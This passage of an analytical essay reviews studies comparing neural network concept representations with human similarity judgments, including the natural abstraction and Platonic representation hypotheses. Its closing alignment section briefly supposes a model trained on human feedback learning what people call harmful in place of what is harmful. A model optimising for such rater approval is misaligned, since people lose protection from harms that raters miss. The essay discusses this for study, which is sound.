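A shortage of text can't explain the drop either. The full Wikipedia collection includes every nature article, so it mentions each animal at least as often, but its vectors match human judgments much less well. A likelier reason is that it mixes different uses of the same word, such as the seal in the sea and the seal on a document. Even when "bear" means the animal, an article about a coat of arms contains little of what people consider when they compare bears with whales. The drop may be smaller for vehicles because words like "truck" mean much the same thing in most articles.

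This may also explain GloVe's poor result on birds. Flechas Manrique and colleagues used vectors learned from news and Wikipedia, and found correlations of 0.20 for birds and 0.66 for vehicles. Iordan and colleagues found close to the same with all of Wikipedia, 0.15 for birds and 0.64 for vehicles. Perhaps GloVe would have matched people about as well on birds as on vehicles if it had learned from field guides.

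The experiment didn't include a social domain. It could be extended by training vectors on articles about workplaces and testing them on occupations. The effect may also be weaker in large language models, which don't depend on a single vector per word.

### Captions, instructions and the choice of task

Training method clearly affects how closely networks match people. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared people with 86 networks, mainly vision models. In one task, 91 people saw 120 photographs from THINGS, one at a time, and had to learn which of two dinosaurs would want each object as a gift. The hidden rule depended on how metallic the object was, or how much it had to do with food or with animals. In a second task, 82 people chose one photograph from each pair to earn points,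 which followed the same kinds of rule.

The researchers gave a simple statistical learner each network's vectors for the pictures a participant saw, along with the answers that participant was shown, and used the learner's estimates to predict the participant's next choice. Caption-trained networks took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second.

Those networks had also been trained on far more pictures than most of the others. Demircan and colleagues therefore compared networks that another team had trained on the same set of about 15 million captioned pictures. Some learned to match pictures with captions. Others were trained without the captions and learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. The caption-trained networks predicted people's choices better at every network size, and networks trained in both ways did best. This is good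 evidence that the training method has an effect, although a picture with a caption carries more information than a picture alone.

The paper reports the results for metal, food and animals together, so it doesn't show that captions help more with some kinds of concept than with others. The odd-one-out work by Muttenthaler's team is better evidence for an uneven effect, because caption-trained networks had their largest advantages on royal and sports objects.

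The choice of task also matters. Networks that did well on the learning tasks tended to do well on the THINGS odd-one-out choices, with a correlation of 0.54 across networks. Scores on the learning tasks correlated less with scores on Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings (0.35), and negatively with a measure of whether networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do (−0.48). Larger networks predicted people better in the learning tasks, although size had made almost no difference to odd-one-out choices. Scores from different tasks therefore aren't comparable, even for the same networks.

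For language models, the most important ingredient seems to be *instruction tuning*, which is extra training in responding to requests. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned the answers into a map with 30 dimensions, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit a map of human judgments as closely as possible. The score was

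R² = 1 − (squared distance left over) / (total squared spread of the human map)

The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. Instruction tuning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.10 to 0.46 and that of the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 from 0.14 to 0.46. Some of this improvement probably has nothing to do with concepts. A model that often fails to reply with only an object's name, as instructed, will give noisy answers, and its map will look less human even if its vectors contain the right information.

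Other factors mattered less. Models with longer vectors matched people better. Training on images predicted slightly lower agreement once the researchers controlled for the other factors, but few of the models had such training. Newer models don't always match people more closely. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some small open models that do much worse on standard tests of ability.

Studdiford and colleagues repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words. Instruction tuning raised R² by an estimated 0.235 for emotions and 0.135 for objects. If that difference is real, untuned models could match people better on objects than on emotions, and tuning would reduce the gap. But the difference is only about 1.9 times its standard error, and a gain of 0.1 may not represent the same improvement on both maps.

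The study also reports that models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, the reverse of the gradient. This result deserves little weight. The study used only seven containers and ten pieces of furniture, compared with 20 animals and 31 foods, and small groups are easier to fit. Any two points can fit any other two exactly after rotation, shifting and rescaling, so a category of two objects would score a perfect 1 whatever the model had learned. With seven points in 30 dimensions, the fit still has a lot of freedom. One of the seven containers is "honeypot", which the study's own list defines as a South African shrub. The paper also calls the measure R² in its text but "error" in the caption of the matching graph, which would reverse the meaning of a high value.

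### Broad categories and ambiguous words

A difference in breadth, such as the one between Peterson and colleagues' animals and their vegetables, can create a large gap in scores even if a model's errors are the same size in both domains. If r is the correlation in the broad domain and u is the spread of human similarities in the narrow domain divided by their spread in the broad one, the correlation in the narrow domain is

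r(narrow) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.8 in the broad domain and the narrow domain has half the spread, the correlation in the narrow domain is 0.4/√0.52, or about 0.55. R² falls from 0.64 to 0.31, which is nearly as large as the gap in share of ceiling between animals (0.64) and furniture (0.29) in the 2018 study. Half is an invented figure, and the real spreads may be closer. But a modest difference in breadth could produce much of such a gap, and recruiting more raters wouldn't remove it, because the errors come from the model.

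Ambiguous words are another problem when people judge pictures and models are given only words. For the 128 objects, people had judged photographs, so the mouse was clearly an animal. The language models were given only the word "mouse", in a set that also contained "computer screen". Studdiford and colleagues found that models placed words with several meanings further from where people placed them. This could lower the scores for animals in particular, since "fly" and "mouse" have other common meanings and "bathtub" doesn't.

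The same analysis found closer matches for more concrete objects and for more typical members of a category. Its 128 objects were all things that people can photograph, so it provides little evidence about words such as "justice". But Xu, Peng and colleagues found no reliable overall link with concreteness in their much larger set of words.

The effect of word frequency is harder to isolate. The analysis included three heavily overlapping measures of frequency at once, so each can look unimportant even if frequency matters. The Wikipedia experiment does show that more occurrences of a word don't guarantee a better match.

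How well a network matches people could also depend on whether they are judging something visible. Image networks did badly on crowns and rackets, while the text-trained LLaMA model did badly when people matched objects by color. Both failures could come from missing information rather than the kind of concept. To test this, people could compare the same birds twice, once by plumage and once by diet. If an image network matched people's judgments only on plumage, visibility would explain the difference, since the birds would be the same.

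### Animals beside social scenes

Social judgments can be very consistent. For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people judged the goals and relationships of moving shapes in 100 PHASE animations, with 20 people per animation. The average answers from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relationships. These animations are simpler than real life and have correct answers, which presumably makes it easier to agree. Still, the results show that social concepts don't inherently have a low noise ceiling like the one Garcia and Isik report for their clips.

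The table compares VGG's share of ceiling on the 2018 animal photographs with X3D-M's share on the social clips. X3D-M was the best video network on those clips before any training on human choices. The last two rows correct for the likely errors in the published ceilings.

| | Animal photographs | Social clips |
|---|---|---|
| Best network's R² | 0.58 | 0.124 |
| Published ceiling | 0.90 | 0.213 |
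| Share of published ceiling | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Likely ceiling | 0.95 | up to 0.46 |
| Share of likely ceiling | 0.61 | 0.27 or more |

Based on the published figures, networks seem to capture nearly as much of what people agree on about social scenes as about animals. But if the ceiling for the clips is really 0.46, the proportion captured for social scenes would fall to 0.27, far below that for animals, as the gradient predicts.

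Neither comparison is strong evidence. The animal score is a squared ordinary correlation with averages of ten ratings, while the clip score is a squared rank correlation with a handful of odd-one-out choices. VGG is an older image classifier and X3D-M is a video network, so they differ in generation as well as in training. Each is the best performer in its group, and the best score owes more to luck when a team tries more networks. The median video network had an R² of about 0.09, which is 42% of the published ceiling, compared with 58% for X3D-M. The choice of domain matters just as much. VGG reached only 0.24 to 0.29 of the ceiling on furniture, so the social clips might look harder than animals but no harder than furniture.

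### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give the same task to the same models in every domain, and it would need many more categories than any of these studies used. Adding more pairs of birds makes the score for birds more precise, but it doesn't show whether birds are typical of living things. In the GloVe study of eight categories, the correlations varied within each kind of concept with a standard deviation of about 0.11. A standard rule for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d is

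categories of each kind ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 between living things and social categories would require 16 × 0.0123 / 0.01, or about 20 categories of each. The living things would then include beetles, trees and snakes as well as birds, and the social categories would include sports, family roles and religious offices as well as occupations.

The researchers would then choose items so that the categories had similar breadth, concreteness and word frequency. To match breadth, they could use the same comparison items for every category, because people who see only birds may use the whole rating scale for small differences between birds. People and models should both see words, or both see pictures. "Dentist" and "otter" could be reasonable matches, but no animal is as abstract as "justice". Evaluative concepts would therefore need to be compared separately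 with abstract words that carry no judgment, such as "duration".

It would be better to match reliability across domains by recruiting more raters than by dropping the items people disagree about, because dropping them would remove part of what the gradient describes. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.3 in one domain and 0.15 in another, averages of 21 raters in the first and 51 in the second would both have a reliability of 0.9. Researchers should also report the correlations between individual raters, so that readers can see how much people disagreed before averaging.

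The researchers should report results for every model they test, or choose the best one using a separate set of items. Some of the models should be small ones trained from scratch on balanced amounts of text about nature, manufactured goods and social life. The researchers could then change the balance and see whether the order of the domains changes too.

The raters should come from several populations, including people who live off the land and people who rarely see a wild animal. Lewis and colleagues found that languages agree more about meanings within a domain than across domains, so comparing priests only with other clergy could miss most of the cultural variation. The test should also include comparisons across domains, such as whether a priest is more like a judge or a sheepdog. The models' training languages should vary too, because a model trained mainly on English might match Americans'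 judgments about occupations but very few of Guatemalan farmers' judgments.

If networks still matched human concepts better for living things in every population and with every balance of training text, the kind of concept would be the best remaining explanation. If that advantage changed with the training text, as it did for animals and vehicles, the differences between kinds of concept in networks would mostly reflect their training data.

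## Does agreement show that the world fixes a concept, or that networks copy people?

Agreement with people is weak evidence that the world fixes a concept, because nearly all the networks in these studies learned from labels, captions or text that people wrote. A network may match people on birds because birds fall into real groups, or because people supplied the bird names. Even a fair test that found closer agreement on living things couldn't show by itself which explanation is right. Networks trained without labels or captions give better evidence, as do comparisons between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on words. These networks share some broad groupings, but there is very little evidence on whether they share more groupings for living things than for anything else.

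### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different learners will settle on the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, divides it into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary of the system contains all the information that is relevant far away from it; people's everyday concepts are these summaries; and a wide variety of learners, not just people, end up with roughly the same ones.

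One of Wentworth's examples is a box of bouncing balls. Small errors in estimating each ball's position grow until nobody can predict where it will be. The only information that lasts is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, so anyone predicting the box's later behavior has to use those three numbers.

*Alignment By Default* applies the idea to trees. The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, so a learner with limited memory does better to store the concept "tree" than the positions of the cells. *Alignment By Default* also notes that some networks trained only to predict data have a single neuron, or a single direction in their vectors, that responds to trees.

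*Natural Latents* (2025) turns this into mathematical conditions. A concept has to account for the connections between the parts of a thing, and a learner has to be able to recover it from different parts. "Duck" nearly meets both conditions. Once you know that a bird is a duck, you learn little more about its feet from its bill, and you could identify it as a duck from either one. When a concept meets these conditions, two agents with different models of the same world can in principle translate it between their models. Many occupations fit the conditions less well than "duck" does. You can't identify a dentist from her shoes, for example. But a police officer in uniform fits about as well as a duck, so the conditions don't neatly separate natural kinds from social categories.

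### From people to networks

The argument that leads from the folk-biology gradient to networks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People agree most about living things because the features of living things go together in the world.
2. Any capable learner with enough data about that world will find the groups whose features go together.
3. Networks are capable learners, and they don't get these groups from people.
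4. Therefore networks should match people best on living things, and if they do, the world is what fixes those concepts.

The evidence for the first premise is reasonably good for classification and much weaker for similarity. The second premise is roughly the natural abstraction hypothesis. The argument also depends on the third premise, which is false for most of the networks tested so far.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network would match people on birds with probability 0.9 if the world fixes the concept and 0.8 if the network only copies people. A match would then multiply the odds that the world fixes the concept by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 53%. If the network had no human help and would match people by luck only 10% of the time, a match would multiply the odds by 9 and should move that person to 90%.

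The prediction in the conclusion has mostly failed too, but that doesn't refute the second premise, because the networks may not have had enough of the right data.

### How people get into the training data

Labels and captions show a network which distinctions people care about. A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that a network trained to predict English captions for pictures will learn the concepts of English speakers, whether or not those concepts are natural.

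Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, came close to isolating this effect. They compared image networks with the same architecture, training pictures and random starting points. Some learned to predict category labels, and others the vectors that a language model gave to captions of the pictures. Sixty-three people had arranged 100 photographs by similarity and, in another session, 100 captions of those photographs. The networks that learned from caption vectors matched both arrangements better.

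Simkova and colleagues take their results to mean that concepts reflect stable relations in the external world. That may be true, but the comparison between the networks supports the idea that networks copy people at least as well. The pictures were the same for both kinds of network, and agreement was higher when the training target contained more of what people say about pictures.

The choice of labels affects how well networks match people even without captions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained on very broad labels matched people better than networks trained on fine ones in every category of THINGS objects, including animals, food, tools and vehicles. Because the improvement was so general, broad labels are unlikely to explain why networks match people better on some kinds of concept than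 on others.

People also choose which networks to build and keep. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often aim for systems that reason and perform like humans, which could make networks look more human even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

For text models, high agreement may show little more than that people write about something a lot. GloVe did well on the sizes of mythological creatures, which don't exist and so can't be measured. A high score for first names or occupations could come about in the same way, but so could a high score for a natural kind such as whales, since a text model learns about whales only from what people write.

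### When low agreement is only missing input

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because it may only reflect a lack of exposure. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of an isolated Sentinel Islander who probably has no concept of a laptop. This doesn't count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because he has never come across a laptop. It would count against the hypothesis if he moved to a city, used a laptop for ten hours a day as a programmer and still had no concept of one.

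Image networks trained only on ImageNet learn from pictures of objects such as crowns and thrones, but not from the social practices that make those objects royal, such as inheriting a kingdom. Their poor scores on royal objects are therefore very little evidence about whether "royal" is a natural concept.

If this defense counts every failure as missing input, though, no result could count against the hypothesis. Researchers would need to state beforehand how much input is enough, as in the example of the programmer. The Wikipedia experiment is hard to explain by missing input, because adding other articles to the nature ones took nothing away, yet it made the match on animals worse. A better learner might still have learned more from the same text.

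### Learning without labels or captions

A network that learns from pictures alone, without labels or captions, can't copy names. DINOv2, a widely used image network, learned this way. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained without labels developed vectors much like those of networks trained with them. They also cite evidence that such networks match people on which pictures look alike. So human labels can't explain all the agreement.

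Huh and colleagues found something similar for color. They derived one arrangement of colors from which colors occur together in photographs, and others from color words in text. The arrangements were roughly the same, and all resembled the way people perceive colors. This result isn't fully independent of people either, because engineers design cameras around human eyesight and people decide what to photograph.

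Captions still improve the match with human concepts, as Demircan's team found by comparing networks trained on the same pictures with and without them. Most plausibly, pictures alone produce part of the match, and human language produces much of the rest. None of this work compares animals with objects such as chairs, so it can't show whether networks need less language to match human concepts of living things.

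### Do networks converge on one another?

Networks that learn from different data could also agree with one another, which would be some evidence that they are picking up the same structure in the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues argue that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar vectors. Better language models also matched vision networks more closely.

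They compared language models with vision networks using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures whose vectors were nearest in the vision network, and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model. The score is the share of neighbors that match:

score = (number of shared neighbors) / k

where k is the number of neighbors, here ten. Unrelated networks would score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01. The highest score was about 0.16, so between one and two neighbors out of ten were the same. That is far above chance and also far below 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether it counts as strong agreement.

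Their theoretical argument says that certain networks learn to make two things similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If feathers and beaks each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict (0.005/0.0001), and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.9. Crowns and thrones with the same frequencies would get the same similarity, because the formula depends on how often things occur together, not on whether evolution or a monarchy is responsible. So even if the theory is right, it predicts the folk-biology gradient only if living things have more reliable bundles of features.

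The proof also assumes that pictures and words carry the same information. Huh and colleagues admit that this is often false, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They expect networks to converge only as far as their inputs overlap. If they are right, networks trained on pictures should agree only weakly with networks trained on text about many social and evaluative concepts, because one input lacks information that the other carries.

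### The replies

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that networks with longer vectors can look more similar even when they are unrelated. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For a 12-layer and a 32-layer network, that means picking the best of 384 comparisons.

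Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the items, so that a picture no longer went with its own caption, and recalculating the score many times. They counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled data rarely exceeded. When they compared whole arrangements of vectors, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors were.

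*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend, so convergence of whole arrangements remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Some compare distances, and others compare only which items are near each other.

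Similarity between networks needn't come from the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design and the method of measuring it.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises the most relevant objection for concepts. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. With millions, they may pick different good matches for a picture of a car. A vision network might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about another car of the same model.

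For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbors, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLlama stayed about the same regardless of the number of items. They conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but a different arrangement of the details.

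Their other figures support this less clearly. On ImageNet, they measured how well vision and language networks agreed about the similarities between classes, using each class's average vector. The correlation was 0.79, which is 84% of the correlation between the least similar pair of vision networks (0.94). For similarities between pictures within a class, agreement was 77% to 85% of the level among vision networks. By these numbers, the networks agree about as well within classes as between them.

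Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language networks, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Short captions leave out a lot, so missing input explains part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, unless captions of several paragraphs still omit something important.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on the structure that generates their observations. This version fits the evidence better than the claim that they converge on reality itself. Photographs and captions mostly record what people found worth recording, so networks could converge on the structure of those records without learning how the world is divided independently of what people choose to record.

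### The few results by domain

This research on convergence provides almost no evidence on how kinds of concept differ. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the match between vision and language models follows human judgments, but leaves to future studies whether the match is better for "dog" and "chair" than for "freedom" and "justice". Even that comparison would group a living thing with an artifact, so it would not isolate natural kinds.

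*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) comes closer. It tested more than 100 concepts in models that handle both pictures and text. The method takes a model's representation of a concept from text, creates an image to match it, and has another model identify what the image shows. Without a hint about the category, only animals reliably produced recognizable images, while objects, famous people, emotions and school subjects did not.

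This result seems to support the gradient, particularly because animals did better than objects. But failing to create a good image doesn't prove that the representations differ, as the paper acknowledges. A picture of an elephant is also much easier to recognize than a picture of geography.

A study of color associations found a similar pattern. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), the best caption-trained models often matched people as well as people matched one another on food, animals and plants. They did very badly on subjective and pop-culture concepts such as danger, hope and feminism. (The paper also lists "tractor" among these, which is hard to call abstract.)

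For concepts such as "pig" and "banana", the models matched the bright, idealized colors that people remember rather than the actual colors. If the world had fixed the answer, the models should have matched the color of real pigs. So this agreement about a living thing is evidence that the models copied people, although at first it seems to be what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

People write and draw a great deal about danger, often in red, so the failure on danger also suggests that plenty of human material doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the association people share.

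Concreteness may account for some of these differences. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) concludes that concreteness drives agreement between people and language models on word meanings. Xu, Peng and colleagues found no such link overall, so this isn't settled. If concreteness is what matters, networks should match the human concept of a pig better than that of hope, but no better than that of a chair.

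### Comparison with scientific taxonomy

Scientific classification provides a standard other than popular opinion. According to *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024), experts check some concepts against physical and social reality, while most everyday words get their meaning from social and linguistic practice. Biologists classify whales and bats as mammals even though they look very different, and many psychology students wrongly think that spiders are insects. A network that classified animals as biologists do, even where most people disagree, would be doing more than copying the majority.

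*Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* compares language models with WikiData, a large public database of facts. The models organized concepts in ways very similar to WikiData, and bigger and better models were more similar. As the paper notes, WikiData holds collective, institutional knowledge. People wrote both the database and the training text, so the match doesn't show that either follows divisions in nature.

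The same problem would affect a test of whether language models classify bats correctly, because their training text surely includes the fact that bats are mammals. An image network trained without labels would be a cleaner case. If it grouped bats with mice, that would suggest appearance contains enough information to identify the biological group. If it grouped them with birds, its classification would match that of the Itza' Maya but not that of biologists. A network trained only on DNA would be even more independent, and researchers could compare its groups with those of people who have never read any biology.

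For now, the agreement between Maya villagers and biologists is better evidence about nature than any network's score, because neither group learned its categories from the other. But even science involves some convention. In 2006, astronomers voted to reclassify Pluto as a dwarf planet, although Pluto itself had not changed.

### Social concepts as real patterns

A concept can depend on people and still pick out something real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called a regularity a *real pattern* if noticing it helps people describe or predict things. The role of mayor is an example, because if you know who the mayor is, you can predict who will sign the budget and who will get the blame when the snow isn't cleared.

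A comment on Wentworth's post similarly argues, in his terms, that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential people use it, because others then need it to predict what happens far away. Wentworth agrees and says the same is true of trees. If only one tree were left, much of its DNA sequence would not help predict anything else. The sequence is informative because many trees have similar ones. By the same reasoning, paper becomes a currency when many people, rather than just one, treat it as money.

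What people say and do is part of what makes someone a mayor. If everyone stopped treating that person as mayor, they would no longer be mayor. Whales would still breathe air if everyone started calling them fish, so what people say and do about whales is indirect evidence about them. A network that learns about mayors by copying people is therefore learning from the right source, and high agreement on social concepts doesn't show that those concepts are unreal.

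Social concepts still depend on history in a way that the concept of a whale doesn't. Another point in the comments is that a concept is easier to recover from the world if it depends mostly on the thing itself, and not on human instincts or culture. The concept of a tree seems more likely to meet that condition than the concept of justice. Networks trained on the records of two separate societies might learn the same concept of a whale but quite different concepts of a fair punishment, even if both concepts of punishment were useful in their own societies.

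Wentworth argues that cultures vary because the world offers a limited set of natural concepts and people choose from it according to their needs. People on a tropical island may never use "snow", but if they form the concept, it will be close to everyone else's. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes this from the stronger claim that one set of concepts is right for everyone. The concepts of Polynesian navigators and modern sailors, for example, differ so much that each group has trouble understanding the other.

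The weaker claim fits kinship, where each society's words for siblings follow one of a short list of systems. But it is harder to test, because any disagreement between cultures could mean that they use different systems from the same list. For the hypothesis to be useful, researchers have to specify the list before they look at the data.

### What this means for AI alignment

The natural abstraction hypothesis matters for *AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People's wants are about things like other people, trees and cars, not particular arrangements of atoms. If an AI system has roughly the same concepts as people, its designers might be able to identify the right one inside it. Otherwise, an instruction to protect people could mean something quite different to the system.

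Wentworth thinks that "human" is as natural a concept as "tree". He is less sure about human values, which he treats as a property of humans, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. In *Alignment By Default*, he gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict things will represent human values in a simple way, but only about a 10% chance that this would lead to a well-aligned system without some further breakthrough.

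In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts will translate into the internal concepts of a powerful AI. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety researcher who doubts this, is basically right. The studies of human–model agreement provide little evidence about which of them is right, because most test whether models give the same answers as people, and similar answers can come from different concepts.

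"Harm" shows the difficulty better than "person" does, because it is evaluative. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that a system able to learn human values could also learn "what humans say about values", and that a system that learned the latter would score better if the training signal comes from human feedback. On a rating task, a model that learned what people call harmful would do at least as well as one that learned what is harmful. The two models would disagree about a chemical that was slowly poisoning a town without anyone noticing.
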